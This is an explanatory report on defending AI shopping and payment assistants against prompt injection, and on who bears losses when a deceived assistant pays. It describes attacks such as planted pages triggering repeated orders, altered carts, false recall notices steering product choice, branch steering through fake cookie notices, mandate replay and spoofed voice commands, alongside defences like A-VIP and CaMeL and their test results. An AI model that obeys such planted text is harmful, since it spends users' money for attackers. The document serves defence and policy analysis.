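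Payment limits should be enforced in the wallet rather than through the assistant's instructions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing spending caps, time windows and lists of approved payees as close to the wallet as possible, because whoever holds the key to a standard cryptocurrency wallet controls all the money in it.

### Why one spending cap is not enough

Suppose a user lets the assistant spend up to $50 per purchase on household goods, and a planted page leads it to place 40 orders of $12 each at the attacker's shop. Every order is within the limit, and the user loses $480. If the wallet also has a cap of $100 a week, only eight orders go through, and the loss is $96. A weekly cap alone would let a single bad order take the whole $100. *Hardening x402* (2026), which deals with agents that pay for online services in cryptocurrency, therefore combines a limit per payment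 with a limit per day.

A cumulative cap needs an accurate running total. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company's agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two requests for $4,000 each arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's allowance remains. Either request would fit, but if the software checks both before it records one, the agent overspends by $3,000. The software has to set money aside for one request before it considers the other. It also has to set money aside for scheduled payments, and Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes a payment service that subtracts them from the agent's remaining budget.

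Separate caps also add up. An assistant allowed to spend $100 a week at each of five shops can spend $500 a week in total, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee. A cap that resets every Monday allows $100 on Sunday night and another $100 the next morning, which a cap on spending over the previous seven days would prevent. Even a well-designed weekly cap only slows the loss. At $100 a week, an attack that nobody notices for ten weeks can take $1,000.

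Spending caps can also block purchases that users want. *APEX* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that bought access to online services. A spending policy cut the total bill by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests went through, because the policy blocked those that exceeded the budget. Whether the savings were worth it depends on how many of the blocked requests were useful. In our example, a $100 weekly cap would stop most of the $12 orders, but also the $126 order for running shoes.

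### Where the money and the goods may go

A list of permitted payees stops an assistant from paying a fake shop, however convincing the shop looks. AP2's version blocked every redirected payment in the tests described earlier. But the list also stops the assistant from buying from an unfamiliar shop, which may have the best offer. If the list names a marketplace, it may also allow payments to every seller there. A list of permitted delivery addresses keeps parcels from going to strangers, though it makes sending gifts less convenient. The user has to add new entries directly in the wallet, because an assistant that can extend its own list could be tricked into adding a thief.

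Limits by product category are looser. To enforce one, the wallet needs a list of the items in the cart. If it can identify the payee only as a sports shop, the assistant could buy gift cards there, which a thief can easily resell.

A payment token can combine several restrictions. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that has a usage limit and an expiry date and works only for one seller's Stripe account. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lasts 24 hours and records how much the seller has already charged. The user loses some flexibility, since a more expensive delivery option might require a new token.

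However, software on the agent's side creates these tokens. If it takes the seller's name from a deceived assistant, it can issue a properly restricted token to a fake shop, so the wallet still has to check the seller against the user's list.

Other tokens are much broader. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes tokens from Mastercard and Visa that an agent can use at many sellers, as long as it stays within what the customer intended. They suit an assistant that compares many shops, but they depend more on somebody having defined the customer's intention precisely.

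### Delays and small balances

A wallet can hold the first payment to any new payee, say for 24 hours, and notify the user. The user then has time to notice an unfamiliar name, and the bank may hear complaints about the shop from other customers. Delays would be most useful for bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to recover. They are a nuisance for concert tickets and one-day sales, and they achieve little if the user ignores the notification. A patient fraudster could also complete one small, honest sale and wait, so the wallet should also cap payments to a new payee at a low amount for longer than a day.

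The simplest limit is a separate account with little money in it. If the account holds $200 and can't be overdrawn, the assistant can lose at most $200 from it, even if the user has set every other limit badly. The trading agent Lobstar Wilde, which gave away its entire holdings by mistake, would have lost far less if its wallet had held only a week's spending money.

If the assistant pays from an account with a small balance, the user has to top it up before any large purchase. Automatic top-ups remove that chore, but unless they are capped, they also remove the limit on losses. A small balance protects the user only if the assistant can't reach other money, such as a card the user has saved with a shop.

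### How A-VIP checks the cart

In tests by Louck and colleagues, spending caps and payee lists missed every attack in which planted text added an unwanted item to the cart without changing the total. The researchers designed A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection) to catch such changes, as well as attacks on credential lookups and product choice.

When the assistant requests credentials under A-VIP, it can give the wallet only the number of the current session, and the wallet works out who is logged in. The assistant can't identify the customer by email address, which planted text could change. The wallet returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, for up to five minutes.

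Louck and colleagues tested these rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. It found no violations in a system with three users, two sessions and three merchants. This is good evidence for the design, though a company could still make mistakes in the code.

A-VIP protects the cart by recording what the assistant displayed. When the user sees the $109 shoes, it stores the product's identifier, price and currency. Before payment, every product in the cart must match a stored product and price, the quantity can't exceed the user's request, and the line items must add up to the total. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product. An added warranty that never appeared in the listing therefore fails the check, even if the total hasn't changed. Delivery and tax pass if the user saw or authorised them as separate line items.

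These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests, but they accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks on the choice of product, because those attacks leave no mismatch between records. By comparing records, software can block an altered cart, which differs from the listing, and a forged credential lookup, which names the wrong customer.

For the choice of product, A-VIP can therefore only ask the user. If the user has set no spending limit and the cart contains a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request, the user has to confirm the extra spending. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also required unnecessary confirmations. Louck and colleagues tested it on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right one. It required confirmation for all 16 requests without a stated budget and for none of the 8 with one.

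Louck and colleagues seem too optimistic when they conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing the protection. The user in our example stated a budget of under $120, and the attacker's shoes cost $118. If the budget counts as approval for everything below it, the assistant can buy them without asking. Elsewhere, they apply the confirmation rule to purchases under a generous budget, which would catch the $118 pair but bring back the unnecessary questions. The rule also misses attacks that promote the cheapest product, and it protects only users who read the request for confirmation.

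Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from the cart checks, based on the 68 carts and the logic of the comparison. The result does not come from a trial in working shops, where a legitimate price change between display and checkout would fail the check. A-VIP's secondary scanner, which looks for suspicious text from merchants, wrongly blocked 12% of 50 deliberately difficult harmless texts, but none of 1,000 more ordinary carts. When language models rewrote the attacks to evade the scanner, 79% of the cart-altering instructions got past it, compared with 17% of the credential attacks.

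A-VIP adds only about 20 milliseconds to a typical transaction on a laptop, mostly for scanning text, while one call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Getting it adopted will be harder, because wallets and payment processors both have to change their software. A-VIP also assumes an honest shopping agent, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. The record of displayed products is trustworthy only if ordinary software keeps it and the language model can't edit it.

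### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, acts earlier by trying to prevent untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no web pages, and writes a short program. For the running shoes, the program might search three shops, collect prices and sizes, pick the best pair under $120 and order it. A reading model extracts the information from the pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.

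If a review contains an instruction to email the user's address to a stranger, only the reading model sees it, and the program has no step for sending email. But a planted page could still supply a false account number for a payment that the program does include. To prevent this, the interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, and checks the labels against a security policy before each action. A policy might forbid payments to any account number that came from a web page.

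The policies are essential, but they can also keep the assistant from completing tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), injections succeeded in 138 of 141 cases of one type when CaMeL ran without policies. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed a far smaller share of its tasks.

The cost in completed tasks varies widely between tests. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found a much higher cost on 60 tasks that involved shopping, software projects and daily life. These are some of their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

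| Defence | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks with it. Every task required the agent to react to something it found along the way, such as a login page at checkout, but CaMeL writes its program in advance. Progent adjusts the agent's access to tools as it works, and DRIFT checks departures from an initial plan. With either one, the agent completed some tasks, but far fewer than it did undefended.

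The result may make CaMeL look worse than it is. CaMeL usually asks the user before taking an action that depends on untrusted content, but Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation. Writing good policies also takes work. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because each set of tasks would have needed extensive policies.

Later designs reduce the loss in completed tasks or extend the protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes instructions in advance for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in an older benchmark, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. RANDORI, a design tested in *The LLMbda Calculus*,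 achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If that result holds for open-ended shopping tasks, the loss in completed tasks may be temporary.

If a shopping agent passes text from a web page to a payment agent, the payment agent may treat it as a request from its user, even if CaMeL protects both agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues address this by sending instructions and data separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the new design. The new design lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on the professional benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't measure how much a strong model gains from the extra protection.

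### When a stranger's text has to inform the choice

A shopping assistant has to use some of what strangers write. *AutoDojo* classifies 11 of AgentDyn's 20 shopping tasks as leaving open a detail of the action that the assistant must fill in from what it reads. The user in our example didn't name a pair of shoes, so CaMeL's program includes a step that picks one. If a false recall notice leads the reading model to pick the $118 pair, the program still runs as planned and buys it.

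In a related attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which of the planned steps the assistant takes. In their demonstration, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the assistant to the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking another model to confirm what the screen showed, but attackers could get around both checks.

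A policy could forbid reviews from influencing the choice, but few people want an assistant that ignores reviews. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says the deepest open problem for these defences is tasks in which untrusted content must lead to an action. It notes that asking the user means relying on human judgement again, which an attacker can target.

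*The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separate designs all had trouble with cases such as a payment whose details come from a document the user told the agent to follow. A payee list still helps in these cases. If an altered invoice contains a thief's bank details, the wallet can refuse the payment because the account is new, even though the user asked the assistant to pay the invoice.

### After the payment

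Monitoring after payment can stop further losses after the first. A bank can look for duplicate charges, unfamiliar payees and sudden bursts of orders. In the example with 40 orders of $12, an alert and a block after the third order would limit the loss to $36. The user can also cancel an order after reading the confirmation email if the shop hasn't sent the goods.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends using records of past payments to update an agent's permissions and limits. For instance, a shop involved in several disputes could be removed from the payee list. But payment records don't include the pages that misled the assistant, and storing copies of those pages would create a detailed record of the user's shopping.

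### What each safeguard covers

In the table below, "strong" means a well-built version stops most attacks of that kind, "partial" means it stops some, and "weak" means it mainly limits the damage or helps by luck.

| What the attack changes | Input filters | User approval | Signed mandates | Structural limits | Later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | Weak: false facts look ordinary | Weak: the order looks normal | None: the reason for the choice is unsigned | Weak: a cap limits the extra cost | Weak: few users notice a $9 difference |
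| Cart or price | Partial: they catch some commands | Strong, if the user reads the screen | Partial: they stop changes after signing | Strong: software compares the cart with the listing | Partial: the receipt shows the change |
| Payee or address | Partial: a fake shop needs no commands | Partial: a fake name can convince | Partial: the payee may be wrong before signing | Strong: lists of payees and addresses | Partial: the money may be gone |
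| Credential | Partial: they catch some commands | None outside the wallet | Weak: the lookup comes before the mandate | Strong: the assistant never holds the card number | Partial: the bank can replace the card |
| Memory | Partial: they catch some commands | None: no purchase takes place | None: the note is unsigned | Weak: they limit later purchases | Weak: the cause is hard to trace |
| Replay of an old authorisation | None: there is no new text to inspect | Strong, if each payment needs new approval | Partial: someone must record used mandates | Strong: single-use tokens and cumulative caps | Partial: duplicate charges stand out |

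The ratings for filters reflect a trade-off seen in Li and colleagues' tests, where a strict filter stopped nearly all attacks but also nearly all useful work, while a more permissive one let most of the successful attacks through.

A valid signature doesn't prevent replay, because a copied mandate still has a genuine signature. The wallet has to keep a list of the mandates it has already accepted. For this reason, Aviv and colleagues treat single use as a separate security requirement for AP2. *Hardening x402* describes the same danger for cryptocurrency, where someone who intercepts a valid payment token could submit it again and charge the wallet twice.

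The strong ratings for structural limits apply only to payments that pass through the wallet, not to a card number typed into a web form. Memory has no strong rating. A wallet could require the user to confirm any saved note that changes a preferred shop or an address, but a false note about which brands fit well would probably seem too trivial to confirm.

### The same safeguards against a voice command

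Voice commands are a good test of these ratings, because a false command can reach the assistant as if the user had spoken it. A filter that searches web pages for planted instructions would miss the command, because it isn't on a web page. CaMeL doesn't help either, because it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as *SoK* (2026) points out. The false command would go straight to the planning model. A-VIP would compare the cart with the false request and find that they match.

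User approval works against commands played through a loudspeaker if it requires something sound can't supply, such as a fingerprint. The same check stops an attacker from signing a new mandate by voice, but a spoken command might still get the assistant to buy something under an open mandate that the user has already signed.

Spending caps, payee lists and small balances work as well against false voice commands as against planted text, because they restrict the payment whatever prompted it. An attacker could still use a false command to buy an unwanted product from a permitted shop, up to the cap, but if delivery is also limited to listed addresses, the product would go to the user's own home. These limits fail if the assistant can change them on request, so a wallet should not accept a higher cap, a new payee or a new delivery address by voice alone.

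## Who bears the loss when a deceived assistant pays?

Spending caps and payee lists limit what a deceived assistant can lose, but someone still has to bear the remaining losses. Under payment law, who bears them depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. That law was written for payments made by a customer or a thief, and a payment made by an assistant that a stranger has misled fits neither case well.

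Four things can go wrong when the assistant buys the running shoes. It may enter the user's card number on a fake shop's site, and a thief could then charge $600 to the card. The assistant may buy two pairs for $252 when the user allowed one pair for at most $140. A false recall notice may lead it to buy the $118 pair, for $136 in total, although the $109 pair suited the user better. Or it may order the wrong size by mistake, without an attacker.

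| What goes wrong | Likely result in the United States | Likely result in the EU and Britain | Settled law or interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief spends $600 with the stolen number | The bank refunds most or all of it | The bank refunds most or all of it, unless the user was grossly negligent | Mostly settled |
| The assistant spends $252 against a $140 limit | The user may have to pay | The bank may have to refund the user | Interpretation |
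| A false notice leads to the $118 pair | The user pays | The user pays but can usually return the shoes | Mostly settled for the payment |
| The assistant orders the wrong size | The user pays, unless the shop accepts returns | The user pays but can usually return the shoes | Settled for the payment; claims against the developer are open |

### American debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it (GPO, 2014).

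A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later but within 60 days loses at most $500. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, summarises these rules.

The $600 theft is the easiest case because nobody gave the thief authority to spend anything. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, also counts a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. It doesn't mention a thief who deceives the consumer's assistant instead, but the same rule should apply.

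The second pair of shoes is a much harder case. Under the same commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a family member or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the agreed authority. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. This rule covers any "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

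The regulation's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so a bank would have to argue that the user gave the access device to the company behind the assistant. That argument is fairly strong if the user handed over a banking password or a real card number, but weaker if a wallet issued a token for one purchase, because the user never had that token to give. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the regulation's application to AI agents "unclear, at best".

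The bank could also argue that the assistant is only a tool, like a browser, so the consumer made the payment. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity took a similar view in a dispute about computer hacking. A court that applied that view to payments would find that no one other than the consumer had started the transfer, so Regulation E's caps would not apply.

The user's best reply is that an attacker started the transfer through fraud. Regulation E's commentary gives this argument only limited support, because it describes a thief who obtained the card or code, and an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page may never obtain either.

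The $118 pair of shoes raises less doubt. The user allowed purchases of up to $140 and received a pair, so the payment was within the assistant's authority and benefited the user.

### American credit cards and chargebacks

Regulation Z, the equivalent for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the limit falls to zero when someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and other printed details. A credit-card holder would therefore owe nothing for the $600 theft.

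Regulation Z's rule about family members who overspend is almost the same as Regulation E's, but its comment on fraud is broader because it also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. Those words could cover an attacker whose planted text redirected a payment, even if the attacker never saw the card. This is an interpretation, and a bank would answer that the assistant initiated the payment with the user's permission. Still, a credit-card user has a better argument than a debit-card user facing the same attack. America's Credit Unions complains in *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* that Regulation Z's limits are much more expansive than Regulation E's, which reflects its members' interest as card issuers.

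Under Regulation Z, it also matters whether the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's own conduct made the use look permitted. State law usually determines this. In a case reproduced on FindLaw, an employee of the architecture firm DBI used the company's American Express card without actual or implied permission. The court found that DBI had created apparent authority by paying the monthly bills without objection. A user who pays card statements for months without checking the assistant's orders could face the same argument.

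A card issuer must reasonably investigate a claim of unauthorized use before holding the user liable. It can look at the user's earlier purchases and at where the goods went. These checks work well against ordinary thieves, who send goods to themselves. But a misled assistant will usually send the goods to the user's home, so the delivery address would count against the user.

Different rules apply when a fake shop takes the money and sends nothing, because the user authorised the payment. Regulation Z lets credit-card holders dispute charges for goods that never arrive or arrive damaged. Regulation E gives debit-card holders no such right, but the card networks' own chargeback rules fill much of the gap. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, these rules cover missing and counterfeit goods, processing errors and cancelled transactions. The networks also promise cardholders zero liability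 for unauthorised transactions, but this promise doesn't settle whether an assistant's overspending counts as unauthorised.

Chargebacks do little for someone who receives the wrong size if the shop sent what the assistant ordered. The order is probably binding, because most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

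The user could try to recover the money from the assistant's developer, but suing over a $126 order makes little financial sense. Participants at a symposium of banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates doubted that many consumers would bring such claims, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's paper. Arbitration clauses often prevent users from combining small claims into a class action.

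### Refund rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. If the payment involved a lost or stolen card or credential, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. Customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose the whole amount. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35.

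The directive treats a payment as unauthorised if the customer did not consent to it, and it has no express rule that makes a customer liable for everything a family member does with a borrowed card. The payment for the second pair of shoes therefore looks more like an unauthorised one than it does under American law. The bank might reply that the customer consented to whatever the assistant did, or was grossly negligent in giving it the credential. Whether either reply would succeed depends on how the directive is interpreted.

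Purchases that an assistant completes alone are also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because the user doesn't see the final amount and payee before the payment. They might instead count as payments that a shop starts under an earlier permission. For those, the directive lets customers claim a refund within eight weeks if the permission named no exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably expect. A customer charged $136 under a $140 limit would almost certainly not qualify.

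If a criminal tricks a customer into making a transfer, the directive generally treats the payment as authorised, so the bank doesn't have to refund it. Britain changed this for domestic bank transfers in October 2024. Banks there must now refund consumers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rule excludes card payments and ordinary disputes with genuine sellers.

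As worded, the British rule covers cases where a fraudster deceives a consumer, so a bank could argue that it doesn't apply if the fraudster deceives only the consumer's assistant. That would be a strange result, because the consumer would have had even less chance to notice the fraud.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation that will replace much of the directive, but it did not yet apply in late 2026. It requires refunds when a criminal poses as the customer's own bank, which would not help someone whose assistant paid a fake shoe shop. In Britain, the Treasury was due to respond in the last quarter of 2026 to a consultation covering customer authentication and payments by AI agents. The Financial Conduct Authority should follow with policy statements in 2027 or 2028, according to the timetable in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

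If a deceived assistant orders the wrong shoes, consumer law offers a simpler remedy than payment law. Buyers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, which can be the most expensive things an assistant buys by mistake.

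### Can a bank's terms settle the question?

In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks began to restrict outside AI agents. Citigroup barred them from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions there, and JPMorgan Chase announced a block. Bank of America limited their access until it could establish who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The banks also wanted to keep agents out because, as they told regulators, agents might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

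Citibank then changed its online terms in November. If a customer gives an outside company's agent access to an account, the bank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens, and reports that Wells Fargo's change would take effect on 24 November. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, says the same policy leaves customers on their own when an agent makes a mistake.

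These terms can't override the law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights under it, and Regulation E's commentary forbids agreements that raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. Under Regulation Z, an agreement can change a credit cardholder's liability only by lowering it. If a thief steals a customer's login details from an agent and empties the account, the bank's strongest argument would be that the transfer was authorised, but the customer's agreement to the bank's terms doesn't prove that.

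The terms may matter more when the agent itself overspends. They give the bank evidence that the customer knew the risk and chose to give the agent access, which supports the comparison with a borrowed card. They are aimed at agents with access to bank accounts, so they may not apply to shoes bought with a card token from ChatGPT Wallet.

Regulators have started to examine the terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December the state was investigating whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. A finding against the banks would not necessarily decide how federal law classifies an assistant's payment. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association had found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on such payments.

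### Where each party wants the loss to fall

Banks gain if the law treats an assistant's overspending like a family member's, because they then owe no refund. The Consumer Bankers Association nonetheless presents this as a danger, since customers might lose confidence in electronic payments and would bring their complaints to their banks anyway. The association says its paper does not call for immediate new regulation. It suggests private rules that would bind developers, shops and marketplaces as well as banks. These rules would spread the cost beyond the association's members, but they would also cover companies that can prevent mistakes banks can't see.

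In September 2026, six banks published principles for AI shopping. 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026) names NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One among them. The banks found that consumers did not know whether they would be protected if something went wrong, or whom to ask for help. They also warned that an agent might steer its user towards a payment method with weaker protection. The warning is reasonable, but the banks also have a commercial reason to give it, because some of those methods bypass them. In its own report, NatWest argues that AI makes the role of trusted institutions "more important, not less".

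Shops fear that chargebacks will leave them with the loss even when the customer authorised the agent and the shop filled the order correctly. A shop has little chance of knowing that a false review on another site misled the assistant. But some shops and marketplaces themselves publish the reviews that attackers use.

Card networks earn money when people pay by card, so they have a reason to make agent purchases feel safe. American Express included purchase protection for agent transactions in a product it launched in April 2026, which The Payments Association describes as the first from a card scheme. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard released products to manage the risks of AI agents and were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Identifying an agent helps a shop decide whether to admit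 it, but it takes a promise of a refund to shift the loss away from the user.

AI developers mostly rely on existing protections. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms preserve the user's right to dispute a card payment. A dispute is fair when the shop is at fault, but it could also leave the shop paying for the model's error. OpenAI's general terms from December 2024 limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year. For a purchase such as a pair of shoes, the effort of bringing a claim is probably a bigger obstacle than that limit.

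Consumer groups want users to be able to trust that the agent serves them. In *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, published by the American product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, the organisation's Ginny Fahs points out that an item's position on a page or a claim written for language models can sway an agent. This concern goes well beyond unauthorised payments, because most purchases that result from such influence are authorised.

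### A signed record as evidence

In a dispute, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion of this basic problem at a banking conference in November 2026. A signed mandate would supply the missing information. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that runs a global identification system for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate liability but that reliable proof of delegated authority is lacking. GLEIF has an interest in that conclusion, since proving identity is its business.

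Better proof won't always help the user. Suppose a mandate shows that the user allowed one pair of shoes for up to $140 and the assistant bought two pairs for $252. In the United States, this proves that the assistant exceeded its authority, and the rule on borrowed cards makes a consumer liable in that situation. The same record would be more useful in a claim against a wallet that had promised to enforce the limit, or in Europe, where the lack of consent supports a refund.

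If a thief used a stolen credential, the lack of a valid mandate for the purchase would support the user's claim. A valid mandate for the $118 pair would instead support the bank and the shop, whether the purchase resulted from manipulation or an honest mistake. Under the EU's 2015 directive, a bank's record that someone used the customer's card or credential is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

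The six banks want a fuller record that covers the customer's request, the authority granted and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). A record that included the pages the assistant read could preserve the false recall notice. A participant in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested a related right, modelled on American credit reporting, that would let consumers obtain the data behind an AI's decision and dispute it. Such investigations can be slow and expensive, so they are more practical for a dispute over a $2,000 holiday than for one over a $9 difference between two pairs of shoes.

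### Liability for the party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example by choosing the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that false product claims cost users $1,000 a day. The developer could prevent half of these losses for $200 a day, while banks would have to spend $900 a day to prevent the same half. If banks bear the losses, they have no financial reason to act, because they would spend $900 to save $500. The developer would save $500 for $200, so it would gain $300 a day by acting if it bore the losses instead.

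Developers seem well placed to prevent many of these losses. In tests by Louck and colleagues, false product claims misled some models far more often than others. A developer can choose or train a more resistant model, which a user can't easily do.

But who can prevent the loss at the lowest cost depends on the attack. A marketplace can delete a planted review, and the payment company that serves a fake shop can close the shop's account. Sometimes the user could have avoided the problem with a clearer request. Working this out for each small purchase would cost more than the purchase, so the rule would have to assign whole categories of loss in advance, which would sometimes be unfair. Some symposium participants also doubted that regulators could produce the best behaviour by shifting liability.

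### A shift modelled on chip cards

In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for certain counterfeit-card fraud in American shops. The shop or the card issuer generally bore the loss if it was the one that had not adopted chip technology. This gave both a strong reason to upgrade. The test was easy to apply because a shop either had a working chip reader or did not.

A similar rule could work for agent payments that fail a definite check. A wallet would bear the loss if it paid $252 against a signed limit of $140, and a shop would bear it if it accepted an expired mandate. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper describes a related idea, requiring agents to be certified before they can use major payment networks. The networks could adopt such rules much faster than a legislature, but they would need contracts with AI developers as well as with banks and shops.

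The chip rule fits the $118 pair poorly, because the assistant can choose badly even when every party passes every check. Chips also didn't protect card numbers used online, and criminals moved to online fraud. Similarly, if payment companies blocked altered carts and redirected payments, attackers would have more reason to give assistants false facts.

### A duty of loyalty for assistants

A human agent generally has to act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. An estate agent paid by someone other than the homebuyer, for example, must tell the buyer and get consent. Wagman wants enforceable standards of this kind for consumer assistants, including rules on disclosing paid influence. OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change.

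It is unclear whether the existing duty applies to software. The standard American definition of agency assumes that the agent is a person or a business, and requires the agent to consent to act for someone else. New legislation could avoid this problem by placing the duty on the company that provides the assistant. Symposium participants also suggested banning kickbacks, modelled on American law for property sales, and argued that hidden loyalties could already count as deception under consumer-protection law.

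A duty of loyalty would help a user whose assistant chose the $118 pair because the shop paid for the recommendation, but not one whose assistant was deceived by a false recall notice while acting in the user's interest. The duty of care that human agents also owe their clients would fit the second case better. Under that duty, a developer could be liable for releasing an assistant that accepted a seller's unsupported claim about a competitor when a reasonably careful assistant would have checked it. Courts or regulators would first have to decide how much checking is reasonable for a purchase such as a $109 pair of shoes.
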